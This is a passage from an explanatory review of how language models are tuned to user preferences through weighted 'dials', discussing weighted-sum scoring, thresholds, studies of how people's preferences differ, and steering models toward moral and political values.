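This defense is mathematically correct, since a scorer can take any circumstance into account. But the judgment about how much the other boy matters is then built into the scorer instead of left to the mother, and it is the same for everyone. Another parent who thinks family comes first even in those circumstances would need a different scorer, or a weight that also changed the advice in cases where the two parents agree.

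### Does a weight suppress the conflict?

Spizzirri makes an objection that would apply even to someone whose choices pass the test. The argument in *The Specification Trap* has four steps:

1. Some basic values have no common measure.
2. A formula that gives every option one number ranks every option against every other.
3. Where the values themselves supply no such ranking, it has to come from the weights.
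4. No set of weights is the correct one, so the formula suppresses a real conflict by an arbitrary choice.

In Spizzirri's view, there is no right weighting to find, so better data wouldn't help. Asking people how they want conflicts between their values resolved wouldn't help either, since their answers are further values that can also conflict. Keeping the whole Pareto front only postpones the problem until the system has to act. It must then use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or refer the decision to a person. Spizzirri thinks the last option doesn't scale, and the person's answer would show only what someone chose, which doesn't establish what anyone ought to choose.

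Defenders can reply that a preference dial does refer the decision to a person, and with little effort. Setting one also doesn't commit anyone to a common measure. Someone who gives 60 dollars to a hospice and 40 to a library has decided how to split 100 dollars, without claiming that hospices are worth one and a half times as much as libraries. If several weightings are permissible, as a pluralist may well think, then it isn't a defect that no weighting is correct, and letting each person pick is better than letting an engineer pick for all of them. Spizzirri's example of arbitrary weighting is a content moderation system that balances free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy for everybody at once, with no dial for users.

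The reply answers the charge that offering a dial means claiming that a common measure exists, but it answers less well the charge that the system behaves as if one did. The donor divided a sum once, knowing what she was dividing. A user who sets helpfulness to 0.6 and harmlessness to 0.4 has accepted an exchange rate of one unit of helpfulness for 1.5 units of harmlessness in thousands of future conversations. Many users will never touch the dial, so they will get the developer's default weighting.

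*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the small-improvements argument to systems built to maximize a weighted total, using a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. If Lisbon scores 0.9 for economy and 0.5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores the reverse, both total 0.7 at equal weights. A slightly cheaper flight that raises Lisbon's economy score to 0.91 is then enough to make the system recommend Lisbon. Wang concludes that such a system can't recognize a hard choice. Listing the Pareto front doesn't identify hard choices either, because, as Wang observes, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it.

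Wang doubts that this argument applies directly to ordinary language models, which predict text and don't calculate a total over real options. They can also say in words that a choice is hard. The argument applies more directly to a system with preference dials, because the dials reintroduce a weighted total, exactly or approximately.

Wang proposes replacing the single weight vector with several that are all permissible for the user, and recommending an option only if it scores highest under every one. With economy weights of 0.4 and 0.6, Barcelona still scores higher under the first vector after the cheaper flight, by 0.74 to 0.66, while Lisbon scores higher under the second, by 0.75 to 0.66, so the system would report a hard choice. If Lisbon improved to (1.0, 0.6), it would score higher under both vectors, and the system could recommend it. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it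 to be slower and more expensive. It suits chat assistants better than self-driving cars, because an assistant has time to show the user two replies and explain how they differ.

The scorers have a related weakness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply preference data generally have to pick a winner and cannot mark two responses as incomparable. Wang thinks a button for this would be hard to use, because raters would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty.

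Spizzirri's objection is strongest against a specification that no longer changes in response to what it governs, a condition Spizzirri calls *closure*. A dial is partly open by that standard. A user who dislikes the results can change the weights immediately, but the list of axes and the meaning of each one stay fixed until the developer trains a new scorer. Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. That seems to cover a dial on a writing assistant, but not one on a system that acts alone for days.

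### Technical repairs

Developers have other ways to combine scores. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists fixed weights, weights that change during training, constraints, and *Tchebycheff* formulas, which judge an option by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal. The paper adds that developers can extend these methods to models that follow a user's preferences. The table shows which fixes would help in the five examples.

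| Example | Negative weights | Thresholds | Weights by topic | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying, with identical scores | No | No | No | No |
| The nurse's satire and painkiller requests | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Never deceive" | No | Nearly | No | No |
| The balanced letter | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The dented car | No | No | Yes, if the system recognizes the situation | No |

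*Negative weights* let a user ask for less of a quality, such as warmth, which ordinary weights can't do. If the weights still sum to 1, as Shi and colleagues require, they solve none of the five examples. Without that condition, weights of −1 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness reproduce both of the nurse's choices, but they also make the system prefer a reply that scores 0.1 on both axes to one that scores 0.9 on both.

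*Thresholds* set a minimum for some axes and maximize another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) builds a decode-time method on this idea, taken from Herbert Simon's theory that people often settle for good enough. To test whether a threshold makes sense for harmlessness, the researchers generated 20 responses to each of a set of safety prompts and scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising scores further seemed to have little benefit.

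At each token, the method turns the minimums into temporary weights. It gives a positive weight to any axis that is falling short of its minimum and zero to any that is comfortably above it. With a minimum on harmlessness, the method beat multi-objective decoding by 22.3 percent on win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.

A threshold comes close to what the honest user wants. The system picks the most helpful reply among those that score at least 0.9 for honesty, so neither scoring noise nor a tie leads it to choose the evasive reply about tax. Requiring at least 0.4 on candor and then maximizing comfort also selects the balanced letter. But a threshold can't help the nurse. Excluding the satire takes a harmlessness minimum above 0.8, which also excludes the full dose information. A minimum on helpfulness fails too, because one high enough to exclude the hedged answer also excludes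 declining the satire.

The method enforces the minimum only on average, so individual responses can fall below it. If half the likely continuations score −20 and half score −4, the average is −12, which satisfies a minimum of −12. The researchers suggest using GPT-4's judgments to set the minimum, or human feedback if it is available, and they acknowledge that acceptable levels vary across users, contexts and tasks. A user who wants no deception at all may disagree with GPT-4 about what counts as deception.

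*Worst-shortfall scoring* measures how far each option falls below an ideal on each axis, multiplies each shortfall by the axis's weight, and picks the option whose largest result is smallest. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the balanced letter's worst weighted shortfall is 0.275, against 0.5 for the other two. The balanced letter wins at any candor weight between 0.355 and 0.645. No single weight fits the nurse's judgments under this rule either, because she would need a harmlessness weight above 0.778 for the satire and below 0.545 for the painkillers.

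*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a smoothed version of the worst-shortfall rule with an adjustable setting. At one extreme it becomes the original rule, and at the other the weighted sum. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that follow stated preferences, found the smoothed version more robust than weighted sums when the front caves in, but still limited when the front also has gaps. The three letters, being isolated points, form such a front. The rule also compares a shortfall in candor with a shortfall in comfort, so it would not satisfy anyone who denies that the two can be measured on a common scale.

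Gu and colleagues treat a preference as a direction from the ideal point on the chart of scores. They collect responses at or near the Pareto front, choose those closest to the direction and train on them. With equal weights, the direction runs down the diagonal and through the balanced letter. The method reaches the middle of the front, but it needs a separate round of training for each preference, which a dial is supposed to avoid.

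*Weights by topic* give the nurse what she wants, with a harmlessness weight of 0.9 for religion and 0.5 for medicine. The "dynamic" weights of Lu and colleagues change during training to push the model toward better combinations of accuracy, brevity and clarity, but they don't depend on what a user asks.

Requests don't always fit one topic, though. A satirical novel about a priest addicted to painkillers falls under both of the nurse's settings. Five axes and twenty topics already require a hundred dials. With a separate setting for every question, weights can reproduce any choice between two responses as long as the chosen one is better on at least one axis. But each setting then gives the system no guidance on the next question, and the user might as well have picked the answer directly.

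## How many dimensions human disagreement has

Five axes can reproduce only a small share of the possible patterns of choice, but a few well-chosen axes could still serve nearly everyone if most disagreement falls along a few dimensions, such as caution versus frankness and brevity versus detail. Estimates of the number of dimensions range from one to about a hundred, largely because researchers have counted different things.

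### Three meanings of "dimension"

Some researchers treat a dimension as a category of reasons. They collect explanations of why people preferred one reply to another, sort them into groups such as clarity or humor, and count the groups.

A reward model turns each reply into a list of numbers, often 4,096 of them. In work on these models, a dimension is a direction, meaning a set of weights on those numbers that gives every reply a score.

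In survey research, a dimension is a factor, a set of questions whose answers tend to go together. If people who say God is important in their lives also tend to say children should learn obedience, a single factor can summarize both answers.

Suppose one person always picks the shorter of two replies and another always picks the longer. Sorting their reasons gives two categories, conciseness and thoroughness. A reward model can represent both tastes with one direction, weighted positively for one person and negatively for the other. A values survey doesn't capture the difference because it has no questions about the length of replies.

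### Twenty-one categories of reasons

The best-known small estimate is 21 categories, from *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025). They used 18,319 English comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public collection in which people compare replies from two language models, and kept only single exchanges with a clear winner. For each comparison, they showed GPT-4o the question, both replies and the user's choice, and asked it for the likely reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 labels and then grouped similar ones into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1 percent of the comparisons, and they report that these capture more than 89 percent of the variation in preferences across individuals.

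Clarity was the most common category, appearing in 48 percent of comparisons, followed by thoroughness at 39 percent, accuracy at 29 percent, and conciseness and relevance at 15 percent each. Most comparisons had two labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Humor, organization and following instructions were less common. None of the 21 categories is a moral or political position, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked GPT-4o for the "most likely stylistic reason(s)" behind each choice. If a user who opposes assisted dying picked the reply that argues against it, GPT-4o would probably attribute the choice to a stylistic quality such as thoroughness.

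The subject matter also left little room for moral disagreement. About 37 percent of the chats concerned engineering, technology or computing. Politics accounted for 2.3 percent, or roughly 400 comparisons, and philosophy for 2.9 percent.

The 89 percent figure doesn't measure how people differ, because the researchers did not group the comparisons by person. If every user had identical tastes and cared only about clarity and accuracy, a few categories would still cover nearly all the labels. It is also unclear what the figure is a percentage of. The abstract calls it variation across individuals, and the method description calls it a share of the 4,469 labels. But the counts listed for the 21 categories add up to only 2,752 labels, or 62 percent, so the 89 percent may be a share of the comparisons.

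To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues told 50 paid raters that most people had preferred a particular reply and asked them to tick the likely reasons on a list. The raters ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8.35 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the labels are plausible, but the raters were guessing at strangers' motives, not reporting their own.

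The categories do seem useful for style settings. When the researchers tuned a small model on the comparisons labeled "concise", its replies became about 60 percent shorter. They suggest that a weighted combination of the categories, in effect a set of preference dials, could describe a user, but they leave testing this on individual users to future work.

### What people disagreed about in PRISM

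*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, completed a survey and then rated the replies of 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked for some conversations about the participants' values and some about controversial subjects, so abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up often.

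In the survey, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Dial systems commonly score the first three qualities but rarely let users adjust how well a model reflects their values.

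In the conversations, people also differed in which replies they preferred, even when their prompts matched. In one group of matching prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" In the representative American sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25 percent by chance. The remaining 55 percent isn't all due to differences in taste, since a generally good model sometimes writes a bad reply.

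The importance participants gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how much it seemed to matter in their conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may account for this. But the result is awkward for preference dials, which require people to state in advance what they value. Someone who says that creativity matters a great deal may not pick the creative reply.

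### Countries and neighbors

The best-known claim that values vary along only a few dimensions comes from Inglehart and Welzel's map. EVALUESTEER takes its two dimensions from this map, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Inglehart and Welzel report that together these dimensions explain over 70 percent of the variation between countries in the survey answers behind the map.

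Averaging a country's answers removes the differences between the people who live there. Suppose people in two equally large countries rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, with averages of 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2.5 within each country. The variance is 1 between the countries and 6.25 within them, so country accounts for only about 14 percent of the total variance. A map that perfectly explained the gap between the averages would not explain why one neighbor answers 2 and another answers 8. The same two dimensions may also help to distinguish neighbors, but the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how well.

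In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement within countries. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among a default reply from Meta's Llama and three replies the researchers had prepared. On most prompts, two of the prepared replies leaned toward opposite ends of one of the map's dimensions and the third was balanced. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores.

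Every country had a substantial share of people in each of the map's four quadrants. But the scores formed a single hump around the balanced position, so the participants did not split into separate camps. Some of the spread is also due to chance, because each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven choices. People who picked at random would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey shows that people in the same country differ on both dimensions, but it probably overstates how much.

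Zhang and colleagues chose the two dimensions as a minimum that any preference dataset ought to capture, not as a full account of human values, and found that existing datasets failed to capture them. In English, the 21 language models they tested leaned almost entirely toward secular-rational and self-expression values, a region that held only 41 percent of the human scores. When the researchers drew four replies from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values 15 percent of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30 percent of the time.

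This makes some preferences impossible to observe, because people can't choose a reply they weren't offered. The researchers tried four ways of steering models toward each end of the two dimensions using PRISM's prompts and replies, with GPT-4o choosing the reply that better fitted the target values. All four failed. They then asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" for each prompt and repeated the experiment. The tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, with GPT-4o again as the judge.

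The same method produced a new dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. The typical participant held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. This makes the dataset better suited than PRISM to studying differences between individuals.

### Components and low-rank models

Researchers who work with reward models usually look for directions in the data. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the most variable direction at right angles to the first, and so on. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to about 550,000 pairs of replies. For each pair, it subtracts the numbers the model uses to represent the rejected reply from those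 for the chosen one, and it uses the components of these differences as separate scorers. A few example choices then determine how much each scorer counts for a new user.

With five examples per user, the accuracy of the smaller of Luo and colleagues' two reward models rose from 0.714 with one scorer to 0.900 with 100 components. The gains leveled off at around 100, far more than the three to five axes on most dial systems. But the "users" were sections of a benchmark, such as humor and scientific rigor, not people. With the same model, 100 randomly chosen directions reached 0.848. The components describe how pairs of replies differ when everyone's choices are pooled, so they can't show how one person differs from another. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what each component means.

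In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) name their directions. They ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in a set of decisions, condense the reasons into a short list, and find the direction that matches each item. For everyday moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions included moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and adherence to tradition. Together they covered about 15 percent of the variation among the options, while the best possible ten directions would have covered about 26 percent. For chatbot replies, fifteen named dimensions covered 6 percent. These figures are far below 89 percent because the researchers measured all the ways the options differ rather than how many labels fit into common categories.

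A short list of dimensions can still predict choices well. In an experiment on moral dilemmas, 153 people each made 20 choices, and the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than ten random directions. Much of that gain could come from preferences that most participants share, because the experiment did not compare the dimensions with one model fitted to everybody.

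Low-rank methods assume that preferences vary along only a few directions. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses a table of weights to connect facts about a user, such as age and education, to features of a reply. With 50 facts and 4,096 features, the full table has 204,800 entries, but if five underlying factors account for all the connections, about 20,700 numbers are enough. This makes learning from limited data much easier. However, the researchers assume this structure, so their method isn't evidence that people differ in only a few ways.

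### One shared direction

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested directly whether individual directions help to predict choices. Their method scores a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ for user $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for the reply, and $V$ holds a small set of directions that all users share. The weights $\bar{w}$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the personal adjustment for user $u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one model for the whole population, so comparing results with and without the adjustments shows how much personalization contributes to accuracy.

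The personal adjustments did not reliably improve the model's predictions. On a sample of 200 English-language participants from Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted about 67 percent of the choices held back for testing, 3 points more than the original reward model. Setting the personal adjustments to zero lowered accuracy by 0.0007, with an uncertainty of 0.0019, or about six of the roughly 9,000 test comparisons. On PRISM, a direction fitted to a participant's own choices did no better than one fitted to the choices of another participant picked at random.

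The researchers checked several mundane explanations for this result. The method penalizes large personal adjustments, which might have suppressed real differences. Removing the penalty didn't help, and neither did restricting the test to participants with at least 200 or 250 comparisons. They also fitted the shared parts on 140 people and learned only the personal adjustment for 60 new people. The adjustment lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points with five examples per person, and it still didn't beat the shared direction with 50.

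To check that their method could detect differences between users, Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls with differences they had planted. In the first, they created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked particular qualities, and had them all judge the same replies. In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52 percent of their choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91 percent. In the second, they altered the numbers for PRISM's real replies so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With only 15 comparisons per user, planting this preference raised accuracy from 54 to 83 percent. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal a clear personal difference of this kind.

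The artificial users also exposed a weakness in the usual form of a weight vector. LoRe, an earlier low-rank method, gives each user weights that can't be negative and must sum to 1, as most preference dials do. With only one direction, every user's weight is 1, so everyone gets the same ranking. Allowing other positive weights wouldn't help, because multiplying two scores by the same positive number preserves their order. A long reply that scores 0.8 for detail would still rank above a short one that scores 0.3, so a user who wants brevity needs a negative weight.

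LoRe with one direction predicted the artificial users' choices with an accuracy of 0.51, no better than guessing. Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, reached 0.89, also with one direction. LoRe matched it with two directions, since the second can be the reverse of the first. A dial system without negative weights therefore needs separate axes for detail and brevity, or for warmth and detachment, to serve people with opposite preferences.

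Strong results for personalized reward models also need checking. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe formatted rejected replies as a computer list, with brackets and quotation marks, but left chosen replies as plain text, so a model could identify the chosen reply from its punctuation. After they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, about the same as the original reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

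### Why the null result has two readings

The simpler reading is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, and much of what looks like personal taste is noise. People get tired, skim long replies and make different choices on different days. The shared direction worked as well for new people as for those it was fitted on, as one would expect if their preferences were similar. If so, dials set from past choices would do little for users like these, though someone could still set a dial by hand to ask for something her past choices don't reveal.

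People may instead differ in ways the method couldn't detect. For PRISM, an obvious possible cause is the narrow range of replies that Zhang and colleagues found, because participants can't reveal a preference between replies they never saw. This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, whose designers deliberately generated varied replies.

The reward model's numbers may not separate one value from another. The researchers looked for directions that matched named concepts, and those for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. All the fitted models used numbers from this one reward model, so they could fail to distinguish between two people who disagree about what is right.

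The method also gives each person a single direction across all subjects. It would find no stable direction for the hospice nurse, who consistently wants caution about religion and frankness about painkillers. The planted preferences were consistent across all prompts, and the researchers say their controls don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that take a different form.

What a study can learn about disagreement also depends on who took part. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) notes that personalized methods beat ordinary ones in some studies but not in others, and offers a mathematical account of when they should work. Suppose some replies treat religion with more respect than others, but nobody in the training data gives this any weight. Their choices then don't show which replies a religious user would prefer. Kang proves that systems combining shared dimensions with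 personal weights learn efficiently only if users' weights, taken together, cover every direction that could change someone's best reply. If they do, the total loss from the system's mistakes stays below a fixed limit however long it runs; otherwise, it keeps growing. PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and the main Community Alignment test used 200 people writing in English, so either group may not have met this condition.

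Broad agreement with some noise is a good explanation for everyday requests, since nearly everyone wants a correct answer about a tax form. Real differences that the method misses are more plausible for moral questions, where PRISM's participants disagreed even about how much a model's values matter. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help distinguish real differences from noise. If they repeated choices that the shared direction gets wrong, the method would have missed real differences. If they changed their minds about half the time on those pairs, the differences were mostly noise.

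## Whether more or richer axes solve the problem

The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues studied hardly distinguished "safety" from "values". An obvious fix is to keep the dials but define them by moral values from the start. Researchers have tried lists of values from psychology, moral philosophy and politics, and some have dropped the fixed list.

### Axes from psychology and moral theory

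Psychologists have proposed several lists of values that could serve as axes. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Shalom Schwartz's theory names ten basic values, including security, tradition, self-direction and benevolence, and people differ in the priority they give each.

Axes like these would help the hospice nurse, who thinks that mocking the sacred and withholding dose information both do harm. Suppose writing the religious satire scores 0.1 on sanctity and declining scores 0.9, while the frank answer about painkillers scores 0.9 on care and the hedged one scores 0.3. If the two replies to each request tie on the other axis, any mix of weights on care and sanctity favors declining the satire and answering frankly about painkillers, as she wants. A neighbor who puts his weight on liberty, where the satire scores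 well, would get the satire. Liberty and sanctity would also separate many replies for and against assisted dying, which tied on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor.

But the same problem can recur within a moral axis, since the two citizens who disagree about assisted dying could both put all their weight on care and mean different things by it. *Steerable Pluralism* scores replies in a way that can hide this disagreement. Three crowdworkers judged each chatbot reply in its moral dataset. A worker's judgment adds 1 to the reply's care total if the reply agrees with a rule of thumb about care, subtracts 1 if it disagrees, and adds nothing if care isn't involved. The researchers then rescale the total to run from 0 to 1. If one worker finds a reply caring, another finds it uncaring and the third sees no connection, the reply scores 0.5, the same as a reply that has nothing to do with care.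 The researchers consider this canceling an improvement, and it does reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but it also removes real disagreement about what care requires.

Their system uses target levels instead of weights. A user sets the level she wants on each axis, a language model scores every candidate reply, and the system picks the reply whose scores are closest to the target. This fixes the case of the man writing to his father about the cancer. With a target of 0.5 for both candor and comfort, the balanced letter is 0.07 from the target and the other two are 0.71 from it.

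Targets don't solve the nurse's problem if the only scores are still helpfulness and harmlessness. Some targets reproduce both of her choices, such as 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, but all such targets are below 0.56 on helpfulness and 0.59 on harmlessness. With such a target, the system would rank a mediocre, somewhat harmful reply above one that scores 0.9 on both.

The system was only modestly accurate on a test where guessing would get about half of the questions right. Over a sample of targets on the six moral foundations, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters picked the right reply 58.1 percent of the time, and one with 70 billion parameters did so 58.9 percent of the time. On the five HelpSteer attributes, which include verbosity, the larger model raised accuracy from 59.0 to 68.4 percent. Accuracy may have improved less on the moral foundations because their labels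 are noisier.

Accuracy also fell as the target included more axes. A simpler method describes the target in the prompt and asks the model to choose. It did no better than guessing when the target included all five HelpSteer attributes, and it lost much of its accuracy when the target included all six moral foundations.

### Steering by strength, and values that interact

Larger models follow single values more readily, though not every value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) steered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, toward 32 values from Schwartz's theory, moral foundations theory and lists of rights and duties. A prompt told the model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of these values.

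The result was hard to measure. When several models rated how strongly a text supported a value, their ratings had opposite signs for 48 percent of the texts. The researchers instead had a judge model rank each reply among texts whose strength they had already estimated. This cut the figure to 29 percent, which still leaves considerable room for error.

Support for conformity hardly moved in either direction. Prompts could raise support for hedonism and most of the rights, but could not lower it much. Support for security mostly fell, because the models already endorsed it strongly. Claude 4 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 shifted least, and Grok 4 was among those that shifted most. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

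Mixtures of values were less predictable. The researchers set five values at once, with one strongly favored, two slightly favored, one slightly rejected and one strongly rejected. The strongly favored value dominated the reply, and the rejected values mostly weakened without reversing. When the strongly favored value was universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, conformity could fall even though the researchers had asked for slightly more of it in the prompt.

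Part of the trouble is that values depend on one another. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tries to model this dependence. Each user gives every value a priority from 1 to 5. The system drafts a reply and infers which priorities would have produced it. If these differ from the user's, a language model decides what the reply should say about each value, taking into account which values support or oppose each other and which the user ranks higher. It then rewrites the draft to make those points.

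In their example, a draft defends school uniforms because they preserve tradition and discipline. For a user who gives self-direction a 5 and hedonism a 4, the rewritten reply argues against uniforms because choosing clothes lets students express themselves, and mentions comfort as a bonus.

With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the rank correlation between the requested priorities and those expressed in the replies was 0.80 for the method and 0.71 for a plain instruction on a set of political and religious arguments. On everyday moral dilemmas, it was 0.93 for the method and 0.73 for a plain instruction. As the number of values rose from one to five, a competing method's error grew while this method's stayed fairly steady. The method needs a capable model, though. On two small models, it came no closer to the requested priorities than a plain instruction until the researchers trained them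 on examples the method had produced.

This handles mixtures better, but the user's input is still a list of levels. Giving honesty a 5 and kindness a 3 means only that honesty should take priority in the reply, not that the model should never deceive. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that priorities over a limited set of values may not capture the richness of people's values.

### Choosing the values for each question

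A system can draw on a long list of values while using only a few for each question. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of 31 values, including karma, honor and the African ethical idea of Ubuntu, and a classifier picks the six most relevant to each question. For each of the six, the system shifts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with that value, and the model writes a comment. A main model then uses the comments to write the answer.

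Picking six values instead of always using Schwartz's ten brought the answers closer to the proportions found among real people for all six models tested. When the researchers asked for a particular value or attribute, accuracy rose for five of the six models, by 5.7 points at most. The range of values covered in a single answer widened slightly, and for only four models.

The classifier can also leave out values that matter to a user. One test question concerns destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The classifier picked benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, while the benchmark lists protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. Zheng and colleagues present this as a good match, but none of the six chosen values is explicitly about the environment or property. A user who cares most about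 the environment has no dial for it and didn't choose the six values that shaped the answer.

The steering itself may also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues tried activation-based methods too and found that they gave limited control over how strongly a reply expressed a value. The two teams measured different things, so both may be right, but it is too early to treat an internal direction as a reliable dial.

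### Political axes

People already describe themselves by political axes, so politics is a natural place for dials. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) tested seven commercial models with a 70-item questionnaire that places respondents on four axes: economic (left or market), diplomatic (world or nation), government (liberty or authority) and society (progress or tradition). The models answered with no instruction and under twelve personas, which were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each at three strengths.

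The personas moved the economic, government and society scores a long way. The most extreme authoritarian persona lowered the average government score from about 56 out of 100 to about 6, and the most extreme libertarian persona raised it by 29 points. The persona explained 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent in society scores, while differences between the models explained under 3 percent. But a stronger prompt didn't always have more effect. Five of the seven models were less far left on economics under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle one.

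The diplomatic scores barely moved and stayed clustered near the middle. This is weak evidence that the models are hard to steer on foreign affairs, because the twelve personas varied only in economic and social outlook.

In a follow-up, the researchers wrote personas that took a position on two axes at once, such as a "Faithful Distributist" with left-wing economics and traditional social views. All seven models came closer to the familiar pairs, left with progressive and right with traditional, than to left with traditional and right with progressive. The average gap was 6 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers paired economics with government instead, six of the seven models had more trouble with left-authoritarian and right-libertarian positions than with left-libertarian and right-authoritarian ones, while Grok 4.3 reached both kinds about equally well.

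The four positions each model reached on the economic and society axes enclosed 11 to 33 percent of the available square, depending on the model. On the economic and government axes, they enclosed 13 to 39 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite covered the smallest areas on both pairs of axes.

Steering models on one pair of axes also shifted their scores on others. The personas in the government test took no position on society, yet each model's society score varied by 32 to 62 points from persona to persona. The right-wing authoritarian persona pushed every model into the traditional half of the society axis. A user who wanted free markets and a strong state would also have got traditional social views.

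The questionnaire's design may explain part of the result. Many items count toward several axes, so some corners could be hard for any respondent to reach. The models also had to pick one of five fixed answers to each item, and might do better at arguing an unusual position in their own words. But a Catholic trade unionist who wants both redistribution and traditional marriage is the kind of person separate dials should help, and the audit gives little assurance that they would work for him.

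### Describing a person in sentences

A system can also describe a person in words instead of axes. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) showed a language model some of a person's past ratings and had it write a *value profile*, a short description of the values that would explain those ratings. A second model read the profile and predicted the person's other ratings. The datasets covered opinion polls, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies, moral judgments and chat preferences.

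The researchers measured the information in a profile by how much it improved these predictions. Suppose the prediction error is 1.00 with no information about a person, 0.80 with all her earlier ratings, and 0.86 with only her profile. The profile reduces the error by 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, so it preserves 70 percent of the information in her ratings. On the four largest datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70 percent. Profiles were also more informative than demographic facts in every comparison except the American opinion poll, where political affiliation is a strong predictor.

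How much detail is needed to represent people's views depends on the subject. For ratings of toxic replies, sorting everyone into two profiles preserved 60 percent of the usable information, because people differed mainly in how much offensive language they tolerate. A single dial might work nearly as well there. Two profiles preserved 51 percent for the opinion poll, but a few profiles worked much less well for hate speech, where people objected to different things.

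Sentences can express all five of the cases that weighted sums could not. The nurse's profile can state that mocking the sacred is harmful and that patients deserve frank answers, and the mother's can state that honesty comes first when another boy would take the blame. Profiles also change the predicted answers. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the predicted answer was "moral" with 92 percent probability for a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" with 94 percent for one that stressed the collective good. People can also read and correct their profiles, which is hard to do with a list of 4,096 numbers.

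A profile inferred from ratings is still a guess, though. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They also note that people may not want a system to infer their values, and suggest letting them write their own profiles. They have not yet tested whether people feel well represented.

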